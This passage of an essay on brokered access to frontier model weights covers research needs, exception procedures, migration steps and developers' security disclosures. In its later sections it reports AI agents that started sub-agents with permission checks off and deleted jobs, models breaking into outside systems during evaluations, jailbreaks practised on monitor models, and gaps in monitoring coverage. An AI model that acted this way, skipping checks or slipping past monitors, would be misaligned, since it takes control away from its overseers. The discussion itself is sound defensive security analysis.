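Shlegeris's post for Redwood Research lists only interpretability and perhaps quantisation as work that needs detailed access to frontier models. The list is a good start, but it treats each field as a single case and doesn't distinguish programs that need the weights from people who do. A program that rounds every weight to four bits has to read them all, but the researcher who wrote it may need only the test scores.

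### Interpretability that takes the weights apart

Most interpretability methods study activations, but parameter decomposition studies the weight matrices themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, wrote each matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ,

where piece c responds to one direction, v_c, in the layer's input and adds one direction, u_c, to its output. A second network predicts which pieces the model needs for each token. Training then removes the other pieces, fully or partly, and penalises any change in the model's answer. An adversarial search picks some of the removals to do as much damage as possible. Without it, two important pieces that cancel each other out might both look unnecessary.

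The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, and processing a typical token required 205 of them. They could trace computations spread across several attention heads, and they changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing a single piece.

An activation service can't support this method, which reads every matrix and reruns the model with altered weights at each training step. For now, a weak model is good enough for this work, because the method still has problems even on the small model in the study. The trillion-parameter example is about 15,000 times as large. The small model's output stayed fairly close to the original when the adversary had 20 steps to search for harmful removals, but barely resembled it after 160. If the method improves, researchers limited to small models will lose more, because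 a decomposition explains only the model it came from.

Even then, they might not have to hold the weights. If m_c is the share of piece c that remains, the altered matrix gives

W'x = Wx − Σ (1 − m_c) u_c (v_cᵀx).

This has the same form as a LoRA correction, except that the shares change from token to token, so engineers could extend a training service to calculate it. The service would have to withhold the pieces from the researcher, because together they almost reproduce the model. In the study, the pieces together had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The service could give the researcher diagrams and descriptions of what the pieces do.

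### Replacement models

A transcoder is a network that learns to predict the output of a layer's feed-forward part from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Researchers can study these features instead of the original calculation. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

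In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. McDougall and colleagues trained these only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and size is the likely reason. A model with 100 layers has 5,050 pairs of a layer and itself or a later one. With a width of 16,384 and 131,072 features per layer, the transcoder would have

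131,072 × 16,384 × (100 + 5,050) ≈ 11 trillion

parameters, 11 times as many as the example model it explains.

The broker lacks two features. Transcoders require activations from inside each layer, but the rule that protects secret weights allows reads only between whole layers. The developer could relax that rule if the activations went straight to isolated analysis machines. They would have to go there anyway, because 300 million tokens would produce about 2 petabytes. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned some of their networks by inserting them into the model and sending gradients back through it. A broker could do this if it hosted both the inserted network and the training. The broker should protect the finished transcoder as it does the base model, because the transcoder imitates the base model's layers.

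Researchers can develop these methods on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training a cross-layer transcoder for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. But researchers can't learn how a frontier model produces a behaviour by studying small models that lack it.

It is also unclear how far to trust a replacement model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model whose activations come entirely from a cross-layer transcoder makes the same top prediction as the original on only about half of the prompts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that a transcoder can turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same answers, though its evidence from real language models is preliminary. These results are a reason to keep some research on the parameters themselves,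 although Bushnaq and colleagues' method no longer clearly outperformed transcoders when they trained and tested both on matching objectives.

A broker can therefore support more interpretability research than Shlegeris's list implies. Reading and adding to the residual stream, which one LessWrong commenter thought would cover most frontier work, is enough for probes, steering, much activation patching and ordinary sparse autoencoders. Replacement models need a few more operations, and of the methods above, only decomposition requires reading the weight matrices. Bucknall and Trager concluded in 2023 that interpretability researchers had to observe and modify weights as well as activations. That may still be true of exploratory work, in which researchers don't know in advance what they will want to look at.

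### Quantisation

Many methods of storing weights in fewer bits first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find out which rounding errors matter most. A broker can offer established methods as fixed operations, but not a method a researcher has just invented, because her code has to read every weight matrix and write a replacement.

There is evidence to support Shlegeris's suspicion that this work needs the final model. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) followed open models with up to 32 billion parameters through their training. Once the learning rate fell, the loss on held-out text and the error from quantisation diverged. A method tested on a checkpoint from before then could therefore look better or worse than it would on the finished model.

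Smaller finished models are imperfect substitutes too. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) tests several quantization methods on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at two bits per weight. The original model averaged 72% on ten tasks. With specially chosen calibration data, SR-V2 averaged 67% and the widely used GPTQ averaged 39%. The special data improved GPTQ by 2.3 percentage points and SR-V2 by 0.9, and according to the paper, these results limit how far a pattern from smaller models applies. On Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, similar data helped SR-V2 and hurt GPTQ at three bits, though only one test measured this.

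The best calibration data may also have to come from the final model. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) found that a small reasoning model kept more of its ability when calibrated on its own answers than on a stronger model's. An early checkpoint would write different answers from the final model. The sampling service can supply the final model's answers, so only the rounding needs raw access to the weights. A developer that tests new methods only on substitute models might release a model that is worse than expected, or pay for more memory than it needs.

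### Performance engineering, pretraining, optimisers and architecture

A kernel is a small program that performs one calculation on the GPU, such as attention. Engineers who write faster kernels change the code that runs beside the weights, as Blum and colleagues did when they replaced the attention calculation for *OrigaMI*. They worked on open models, and a developer's engineers rarely need the final weights either, since they can usually time a kernel using random numbers. Sometimes the values do affect speed. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the weights determine how many tokens each expert has to process. Engineers can usually measure this with an early checkpoint, then check the final model once the new kernel has passed review, which it needs anyway because it will eventually run in the broker's worker.

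A broker can't withhold the weights from the pretraining program, because that program creates them. Researchers can still experiment on small models. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues studied existing training runs of up to 15 trillion tokens, then tested their explanation by training their own models on up to 100 billion, less than 1% as many. Shlegeris says pretrained models might not be very dangerous if most of a model's abilities come from later reinforcement learning, and a developer can test the pretrained models to check. Small runs can't reproduce a fault that appears only in the largest run, so the engineers who operate that run need access to it.

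Until engineers add a new optimiser to the training service, researchers can test it on small models. They should quantise these models as well as measure their loss, because Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' results suggest that quantisation could degrade models trained with different recipes by different amounts, even when their loss is the same.

People who design new architectures gain little from an existing model's weights, which usually don't fit the new design. They train small models and try to predict whether the improvement will hold at larger scale. The scaling predictions that König and colleagues cite suggest that this can work. Researchers do need the weights if they want to replace one part of a finished model and briefly retrain it. They also need to see the architecture, which a broker can hide from most other researchers. Shlegeris was unsure how much a leak of the architecture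 would matter, because he thought architectural changes had brought only a minority of algorithmic progress since the transformer, the design behind most language models.

### Testing whether safeguards survive changes to the weights

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make a thief do more work. Testers measure how much more by attacking the model themselves. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, notes that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while other researchers have found that the best defences last only several hundred steps.

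Researchers can run many of these attacks through a training service, and several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite used fine-tuning APIs. The developer would have to let approved testers train harmful behaviour into the model, and offer full fine-tuning as well as adapters. Even then, testers could not run attacks that change the weights directly.

Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by a and then by b. Its output is the same with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. A small training step changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so fine-tuning initially changes the second version 50 times as fast. A tester who can only fine-tune would conclude that the first version resists tampering better. But someone who stole the first version's weights could rescale them before fine-tuning and remove that resistance.

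*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a related problem in language models. A model trained on filtered data had seemed hard to tamper with, but the paper reports reproducing the same resistance in an unfiltered model, with few resources, by changing how its weights were parameterised. A broker that offers only ordinary fine-tuning could therefore give a developer false confidence that a model resists tampering.

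Tests on a weaker model are a poor substitute for tests on the frontier model itself. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering the training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and another in which filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Without a test on the model it wants to protect, the developer won't know how quickly a thief could make a stolen copy dangerous.

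### Permanent obstacles and missing features

An obstacle is temporary if engineers can specify the operation in advance and its result is safe to release. Most of the hard cases have a part that meets both conditions.

| Work | What the broker could add | What would still need an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition | Training and storage of the pieces | New versions of the method |
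| Replacement models | Reads inside layers, hosted training | Designs the service doesn't support |
| Quantisation | A list of reviewed methods | New methods on the final model |
| Kernels | Test machines with random weights | Faults that occur only with the trained weights |
| Pretraining and architecture | Nothing, if small models are enough | Repairs to the largest run, changes to a finished model |
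| Optimisers | Reviewed optimisers | The first full-scale trial of a new one |
| Tests of safeguards | Full fine-tuning, rescaling, deletion of chosen weights | Attacks that nobody has listed |

The cases in the last column mostly involve new code, and a developer that keeps doing research will always have such cases. Adding operations reduces their number but gives the security team more combinations to check, so an operation that one project needs once may not be worth adding.

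In the invented portfolio, a fixed attribution score would be enough for the two gradient projects. Suppose one of the two projects that read weights needs only each matrix's singular values, which show how strongly it can stretch its inputs. The broker can calculate those and return 16,384 numbers for a matrix with 268 million entries. That leaves four projects, with 12 people, that still need the weights.

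### A procedure for exceptions

These four projects can still get what they need without a standing permission to read the weights. The procedure has seven parts:

1. The researcher states which checkpoint and operation she needs, why the broker can't perform it, and what happened when she tried a weaker model.
2. Two people outside the project approve the request, one from the security team and one who understands the research. (Anthropic has promised two-party authorisation for access to its weights.) Neither can be an AI agent.
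3. The approval lasts for a fixed number of days.
4. The work takes place on an isolated machine, with no connection to the internet or the ordinary research cluster.
5. The researcher's code moves to that machine, so the weights never have to move to hers.
6. A reviewer checks everything that leaves.
7. Access ends automatically, and the machine erases its copy of the weights.

Suppose the researcher has a new rounding method that might store the trillion-parameter model at three bits per weight. The model would shrink from 2 TB to 375 GB and fit on five GPUs instead of 25. In her tests, the method beat the broker's existing one on an open model but lost to it on the developer's previous model, so she asks for the final checkpoint for ten working days.

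The approvers first check whether the researcher can do some of the work with fewer weights. Her method processes one layer at a time, so she can find most of the bugs with five of the 100 layers, about 100 GB of weights that can't run as a model by themselves. She spends the first week in a secure room, at a terminal connected to the isolated machine, and can change her code as often as she likes. The second week's run needs all the layers, but nobody has to be at the keyboard. The approvers review the finished code, record its hash and allow only that version to read the whole checkpoint.

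The isolated machine has 32 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, enough to hold the original and the compressed model together. She brings in 4 million tokens for calibration, about 16 MB of text that the model generated through the sampling service. At the end she asks to take out the test scores and one error figure for each matrix, in a fixed format of at most 1 MB. Even if she hid weights in every byte, she would need 375,000 such files to take out the whole compressed model.

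The compressed model stays in the protected store, under the rule for derived weights. At 1 MB per second, a thief could copy it in a little over four days.

On the tenth day her credential expires and the machine destroys the key to its disks. If the run has failed, the same two people can extend the approval quickly because they already know the project. If the method works, engineers can add it to the broker's list so that the next researcher who wants to use it won't need an exception.

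### Whether a small group with raw access is safer

Shlegeris argues for shrinking the group because a security team can pay more attention to rare permissions. If each person has a 98% chance of not leaking, Nevo's illustrative figure, cutting the group from 21 people to 12 raises the chance that nobody leaks from 65% to 78%. Limiting each of the 12 to ten days a year reduces exposure further, to 120 person-days of access a year, compared with 5,250 if 21 people have it on all 250 working days. But a thief may need only a few hours, so the isolated machine and the export review matter more than the time limit.

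The opposing argument is that limiting access to a small group gives attackers a short list of people to bribe, threaten or hack. If that pressure lowers each person's chance of not leaking to 95%, the chance that nobody in the group leaks is 54%. That is lower than for the 21 people nobody had singled out, but far higher than the 0.2% for the original 300. The developer can reduce the pressure by keeping the names confidential and making sure that nobody on the list can take the weights out alone.

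Isolation doesn't remove every danger. Shlegeris warns that researchers with raw access could practise jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, on the model the company uses to monitor its other AI systems. A jailbreak may be only a few sentences long, so a researcher could memorise it and leave with nothing for the reviewer to find. The isolated machine should therefore record every prompt, and approvers should be especially reluctant to release a checkpoint that also serves as a monitor.

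The procedure can also slow safety research more than other work, because parameter decomposition and tests of safeguards may need exceptions, while most kernel engineers can use random numbers in place of the real weights. Bucknall and Trager found that outside researchers had dropped some projects because they couldn't get suitable access, and researchers inside a company might do the same if approval takes too long. If every code change needed a two-day review, a project with 20 changes would spend 40 days waiting. Letting researchers edit freely in the secure room and reviewing only the code for the full run would cut the wait to two days.

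## Moving research onto the services and finding what bypasses them

Opening a broker doesn't take away anyone's access to the weights. Suppose 80 of the 100 projects in the invented portfolio start using the new services, but nobody changes the permissions on the checkpoint store. The same 300 researchers can still read the weights, and now the broker's workers can too. The new log covers only jobs that use the broker, so a thief would avoid it by copying the weights directly from the store.

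The harm a stolen credential can do depends on what it gives access to, as a theft at Anthropic shows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. If the key had given access to stored checkpoints, revoking it would not have recovered any weights already copied.

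### The order of work

1. List every identity that can read a checkpoint. This includes people, job credentials and service accounts, which are identities that belong to programs such as the backup system. It also includes anyone who could give themselves access, for example by editing the key server's rules or starting a job under someone else's credential.
2. Withdraw the permissions nobody uses, and give each project its own job credential.
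3. Move the projects that only sample text or read token probabilities.
4. Move activation work and fine-tuning.
5. Withdraw the remaining read permissions, apart from approved exceptions.

The security team should compile the list in the first step twice, once from the permission settings and once from the storage system's record of who read checkpoints in the past 90 days. The team can probably revoke permission immediately from any identity that hasn't used it in that time. If an identity appears in the record but not in the settings, the list from the settings is missing a route to the checkpoints. Separate credentials matter in the second step because a shared credential keeps its permissions until every project using it has moved to the services.

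Sampling comes first because it is the simplest service to build and 38 projects can move to it. Another 15 can move to the activation service and 27 to the fine-tuning service. These two services need different kinds of worker, so two groups of engineers can build them at the same time. Meanwhile, the developer can start saving every new checkpoint in a store that only the broker can read. Researchers who want the newest model then have to use the services, and the old permissions apply only to older models.

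For the last step, the storage system can log the reads it would refuse for two weeks while still allowing them, so the team can find forgotten scripts before they break. Once the system starts refusing reads, the team also has to stop every job that began before the change, because a process that has already loaded the weights keeps them in memory even if its credential is revoked.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

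After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company immediately paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, it wrote on 18 August. It restored a more limited and secure way to execute code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some could resume under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

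The new rules required stronger sandboxes for jobs that run untrusted code, including code written by a model. OpenAI also designed its network controls so that an attacker who took over one job or supporting service could not use it to reach the internet or another internal network. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges (permissions that people or programs hold all the time).

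The strictest rules applied to cyber-related work and to Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, had said the company could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. A "significant number" of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

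The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it restarted on 28 August under the new requirements, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. The post does not give the number of other Astra workloads that had resumed by then.

This was a move to stronger isolation, and neither the August nor the September account describes a move to brokered access. OpenAI doesn't specify which privileges were reduced, though they may have included permission to read checkpoints. A job in a stronger sandbox can still load the weights if its credential allows it.

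The episode is still useful evidence of the expense and delay involved. OpenAI wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figures. Much of the delay came from stopping research before the new way of doing it was ready. A developer that starts before an emergency can leave the old route open while each project tries the new one, so it should lose less time. It still has to review each kind of job, though. If 100 projects each have five kinds of job and each review takes half a day, five reviewers need ten weeks.

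A developer can also put safety work first within each stage of the order above, as OpenAI chose to. Safety researchers then wait less, but they are also the first to run into the new service's faults.

### Traffic outside Anthropic's controls

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes a route to the company's models that its controls did not fully cover. Anthropic pays outside companies for human feedback, in which contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. The outside companies had vetted these people, but some of the companies had weak screening.

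The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. Anthropic still had the conversations, and later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 random transcripts from the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

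Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that it made other, similar gaps more likely. Anthropic had published its previous Risk Report in February, while the flag was still on, and that report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Testing the known routes would not have found the problem, because this route wasn't on the list. A broker has the same weakness if its designers overlook a group of users.

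The August report also describes an incident on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task there. Anthropic was neither logging nor automatically monitoring that employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and these weren't monitored either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how people noticed. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

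Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. But the report, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), says monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on such clusters. It also says there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but the public version doesn't describe them.

Coverage was uneven elsewhere too. One monitor, which reads both prompts and answers, checks 25% of the potentially impactful tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that involves tools. If an agent makes 100 such requests, there is an 82% chance that random sampling picks none of them. The chance of detection may be higher than this implies, because another monitor, which reads only the model's output, can pass suspicious cases to the first. Anthropic still logs most of the non-coding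 traffic it doesn't monitor. A developer should report recording and monitoring separately, because investigators can go back to a recorded conversation that no monitor checked at the time.

### Five measures of completion

A count of projects that use the broker says little about how many people and programs can still avoid it. Five measures give a better picture:

- **Identities with standing read access.** Count every person and program that can read a frontier checkpoint without a new approval, including those that get access through a group.
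- **Share of GPU-hours under credentials that can read weights.** Count research jobs only. The broker's workers need to read the weights, so including them would make the figure rise as more research moved to the broker.
- **Share of inference recorded.** The log can't reveal what it missed, so the total has to come from the GPUs' activity counters. Any GPU-hour that matches neither the broker's log nor a registered training job counts as unrecorded inference until someone explains it.
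- **Number and age of exceptions.** Measure age from the first approval. Otherwise, an exception that someone renews every ten days always looks new.
- **Researchers' waiting time.** Measure the time from submitting an experiment to its first result, both for the typical job and for the slowest tenth. Record the wait for new operations separately.

In this example, which uses invented figures, 300 researchers, 15 administrators and 45 service accounts can read the strongest model's weights at the start. Six months later, the services are running but the old permissions remain. After another three months, the developer has withdrawn those permissions.

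| Measure | Before | Services added | Permissions withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities with standing read access | 360 | 365 | 13 |
| Research GPU-hours under credentials that can read weights | 100% | 30% | 2% |
| Inference recorded | 0% | 78% | 99% |
| Open exceptions | 0 | 0 | 4, the oldest 24 days old |
| Typical wait for a first result | 20 minutes | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |

After six months, most of the computing has moved and the log covers most inference, but five more identities can read the weights than before because of the new broker accounts. There are no exceptions yet, but only because nobody has to ask for one. Once the permissions are withdrawn, eight administrators and the five broker accounts still have standing access, and another 12 people have temporary access through the four exceptions. With access limited to these 20 people, the chance that nobody leaks rises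 from 0.2% to 67%, using Nevo's illustrative figure.

Waits are longest in the middle period because the old jobs and the new services compete for the same GPUs. They should shorten once the old jobs are gone, but in this example they remain 50% longer than at the start. If waits kept rising, the developer could expect more requests for exceptions and more attempts to get around the broker, so it should treat a long queue as a security problem too.

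### Testing whether a job can still read a checkpoint

A system's actual behavior may differ from its permission settings. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misconfigured third-party environment that gave the models internet access. According to thezvi, models had this unintended access 141,006 times before a retrospective review uncovered it. A job that tried to open an outside web page from that environment could have exposed the mistake on the first day.

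The equivalent test for weights is an ordinary research job that tries to read them. The job needs to read only the first kilobyte of each file, or 512 weights out of a trillion, so it exposes almost nothing even if it succeeds. The testers should also run the same script under the broker worker's credential, where it ought to succeed. If it fails there too, the research job may have been refused only because the script had the wrong address.

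| Where weights may remain | Why a job might reach them | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint store | An old address or a second group still grants access | Try every address and every storage interface |
| Local disks and caches | A loader kept a copy so that the next job would start faster | Search each machine after a worker has used it |
| Backups and snapshots | A snapshot may keep the permissions it had when someone made it | Try to restore one into the job's own folder |
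| Old copies | Someone renamed, converted or merged a checkpoint | Search all storage by content |
| Shared tools | A conversion program can read checkpoints for anyone who asks | Ask it to convert one and return the result |
| Other credentials | The job can start a second job with more permissions | Try to start one |

Caches are easy to miss because they can differ from machine to machine. If 20 of 1,000 machines hold a leftover copy, a test of 100 random machines has a 12% chance of missing all 20. The script takes seconds, so the developer may as well run it on every machine.

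Old copies are harder to find. Searching by hash finds an exact copy under any file name, but misses one saved in a different number format. The search should also look for very large files without a lineage record and compare a few of their matrices with those of known models. It can't reach disconnected laptops or portable drives, so the developer also has to ask researchers what they have kept. They are more likely to answer honestly if nobody punishes them for what they disclose.

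The log needs a separate test, in which a tester sends a prompt with a unique marker through every route into the service, and with every flag that changes how the service handles a request, and checks that each prompt appears in the log. The tester can also test the classifiers by sending a harmless prompt designed to trigger them. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, such a prompt would have been neither blocked nor recorded as a hit, which would have exposed the flag.

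These scripts should run every night and after every change to storage or permissions, but they only cover routes that someone has thought of. The developer should also give a few skilled people ordinary research credentials and several weeks to try to reach the weights or use a model without leaving a record. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by its August report. OpenAI is investing in models that continuously test its research boundaries with simulated attacks. Such models can try far more routes than a person can, but they must be closely contained, because a successful test would put the weights within an agent's reach.

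## What developers and regulators say about access to weights

A developer can test internally whether its research jobs still reach the weights, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what it publishes. In February 2026, Anthropic published an idea for a pilot in which all interaction with its models, including internal research and training, would use APIs instead of raw weights. This would be very close to a full broker. Anthropic then chose two other projects, and its later updates don't mention the pilot. Its other documents describe how it controls access to the weights in the meantime and which people it expects those controls to stop.

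### From a 2024 plan to an API pilot

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. An entry from October 2024 describes the measures Anthropic planned for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. One measure was to give researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". This fits the description of a broker, although the entry doesn't list the operations the tools would support.

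The same plan would replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access that carries as few permissions as possible. It also included fake model weights, which alert the security team when an intruder opens them. Fake weights work better alongside a broker, because research jobs then have no reason to open any checkpoint, and any attempt is suspicious. If hundreds of jobs load checkpoints every day, some will open the wrong file by accident. Anthropic called all these descriptions non-binding.

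The API pilot appeared 16 months later, in the first version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety and security goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves that version, dated 19 February 2026. One goal was to launch "moonshot" security projects, and the pilot was one of seven candidates. The others included continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles and a study of whether Anthropic could use confidential computing, the technology behind enclaves, throughout its research and development.

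Anthropic promised only to begin one to three projects by 1 April, and it could choose projects that weren't on the list, so leaving out the API pilot didn't break its promise. Each project was supposed to answer its main open questions within six months.

By 2 April, Anthropic had chosen its two projects, a prototype of inference verification and a mock secure research environment. The environment was a very small copy of the company's main workflows under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical protection. Anthropic wanted to find out how much such security would reduce productivity. The first phase, due on 15 May, was an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines.

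On 5 May, Anthropic postponed that phase to 30 September. It had decided to put the people and money into a broader goal, "leveling up across the board", which it expected to do more for safety. That goal covers many smaller security improvements and has a target date of July 2027. Anthropic also said that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

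Those doubts apply less to a broker, which isolates only the machines that hold the weights. An isolated research network cuts researchers off from outside software, websites and colleagues. A developer that finds full isolation too disruptive might still be able to use a broker. Anthropic has not made this argument in its roadmap updates.

On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security. It focused mostly on environments where it runs real workloads to measure the loss of productivity, and less on physical security. It had also examined which systems would take longest to adapt for work without outside connections, listed the controls it needs and started putting them into production. It plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

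Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, but the update gives no figure for the loss of productivity the project was meant to measure. The update shows other developers that such a prototype is possible, but not whether researchers could tolerate working that way.

The plan for isolated inference doesn't necessarily contradict the doubts from May, because fixed software suits inference much better than research. Isolated inference servers could also become the core of an internal sampling service, though they would protect only their own copies of the weights.

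### What Anthropic hasn't explained about the pilot

The April update names the two chosen projects but gives no reason for the choice. Anthropic may have decided that the API pilot was too much work, since moving all training to a service is a huge task. It may have thought the pilot unnecessary because many researchers already used tools like those in the 2024 plan. Or it may have included the idea in the mock research environment, where the test workloads could well reach models through an API. The first explanation would be evidence against a broker and the second evidence for one, so outsiders can't infer much from the decision.

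The pilot's scope is also unclear, because only one sentence describes it. "All interaction" would include pretraining, so Anthropic would have had to exempt the pretraining program or run it inside the service. The pilot might have involved only one team, while everyone else continued to load checkpoints.

Anthropic's weight-security appendix from February 2026 doesn't state how many people can read the weights or what share of research jobs load them, which is the most useful missing information about how research works now. Neither its list of ten notable controls nor the list of key measures from May 2025 mentions research tools that work without weight access. This is only weak evidence that the 2024 plan stalled, because Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls for ASL-3 and described only some of them.

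Some of the answers may be in documents that outsiders can't see. Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version of its roadmap and shares the full version with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. Employees may therefore know what happened to the pilot.

By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to keep comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by human staff or AI systems. A broker would produce many of these records automatically. But a developer can also record jobs that load the weights directly, so even if Anthropic meets this goal, outsiders still won't know whether its researchers have raw weight access.

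### How Anthropic controls access now

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it described two-party control over access to the weights. An employee who needs them has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore can't get the weights without also deceiving or compromising someone else.

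Anthropic described this as a rule for employees, without specifying whether each research job needs approval. Research jobs usually read weights under their own credentials. If 300 researchers each submitted five jobs a day and each approval took one minute, approvers would spend 25 hours a day approving jobs. A company with that many jobs would have to approve access for longer periods, exempt some jobs or give most researchers another way to use the model. To judge how strict the control is, an outsider would need to know how it applies to an ordinary research job.

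In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed two-party control again, along with several measures that limit where people can use their access:

- Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems refuse requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.
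- Technical rules stop anyone from saving weights in cloud storage outside the protected area.

These measures stop someone who steals a login from using it on a computer at home, and they stop a researcher from accidentally saving a merged checkpoint to an unprotected storage account. They do much less against a malicious research job that already runs on an approved machine in an approved location and has permission to read the checkpoint. Egress limits slow copying by such a job, but they don't slow unrecorded use or training.

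Anthropic also acknowledged in 2025 that its controls had exceptions and bypasses. It planned to reduce them and to track more closely how quickly it resolved them. This is encouraging, because a company that counts its exceptions is more likely to notice when a temporary one becomes permanent, but the report doesn't include the counts.

Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements that the company called important. Anthropic also holds several general security certifications, such as ISO 27001. An audit is better evidence than a company's own description, but a general certificate doesn't show how many researchers can load a frontier checkpoint. To show that, an auditor would need to examine the permissions on the checkpoint store and publish at least a summary.

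Anthropic's standard has become less specific since then. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required access controls for ASL-3 security, which Anthropic expected to involve "weight access minimization and monitoring". Anthropic would delete the weights if it couldn't meet the standard or find an adequate interim measure, such as storing them on an isolated network.

By February 2026, Anthropic had decided that its lists of required controls were too rigid, but it kept the general aim of being highly protected against most attackers who try to steal the weights. A reasonable argument for this is that a fixed list can force a security team to maintain an outdated control when a newer one would work better. But an outsider would find it much harder to check whether the weights are "highly protected" than whether a company has reduced the number of people with access, at least if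 the company publishes that number.

### Which insiders the ASL-3 promise covers

Version 2.2 calls insiders "sophisticated" if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access, and "basic" if they have no such access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated ones, along with insiders working for a state, from the threats that ASL-3 must stop. The label "sophisticated" is slightly misleading, because these insiders need no unusual skill.

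Anthropic made this change on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. According to Anthropic's log, the earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The February 2026 report kept the new exclusion, explaining that stopping such people would take more investment in security than Anthropic had yet made.

The promise therefore leaves out researchers who run jobs that load checkpoints, the group that a broker is supposed to shrink. Two-party control and monitoring may still stop such a researcher from stealing the weights. But Anthropic doesn't claim that they will, so a theft of this kind wouldn't show that the company had failed to meet its standard.

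A broker could bring most researchers back under the promise, depending on how Anthropic reads its definition of "sophisticated insider". A broker is a system that processes weights, so if using it counts as access, everyone who sends it a question is a sophisticated insider. In the discussion of cloud hosts described below, an Anthropic employee said they had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and didn't know why the policy used different words. On that reading, researchers who only send questions to a broker would not be sophisticated insiders.

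| Person | If any access to a system that processes weights counts | If only authorised access to the weights counts |
|---|---|---|
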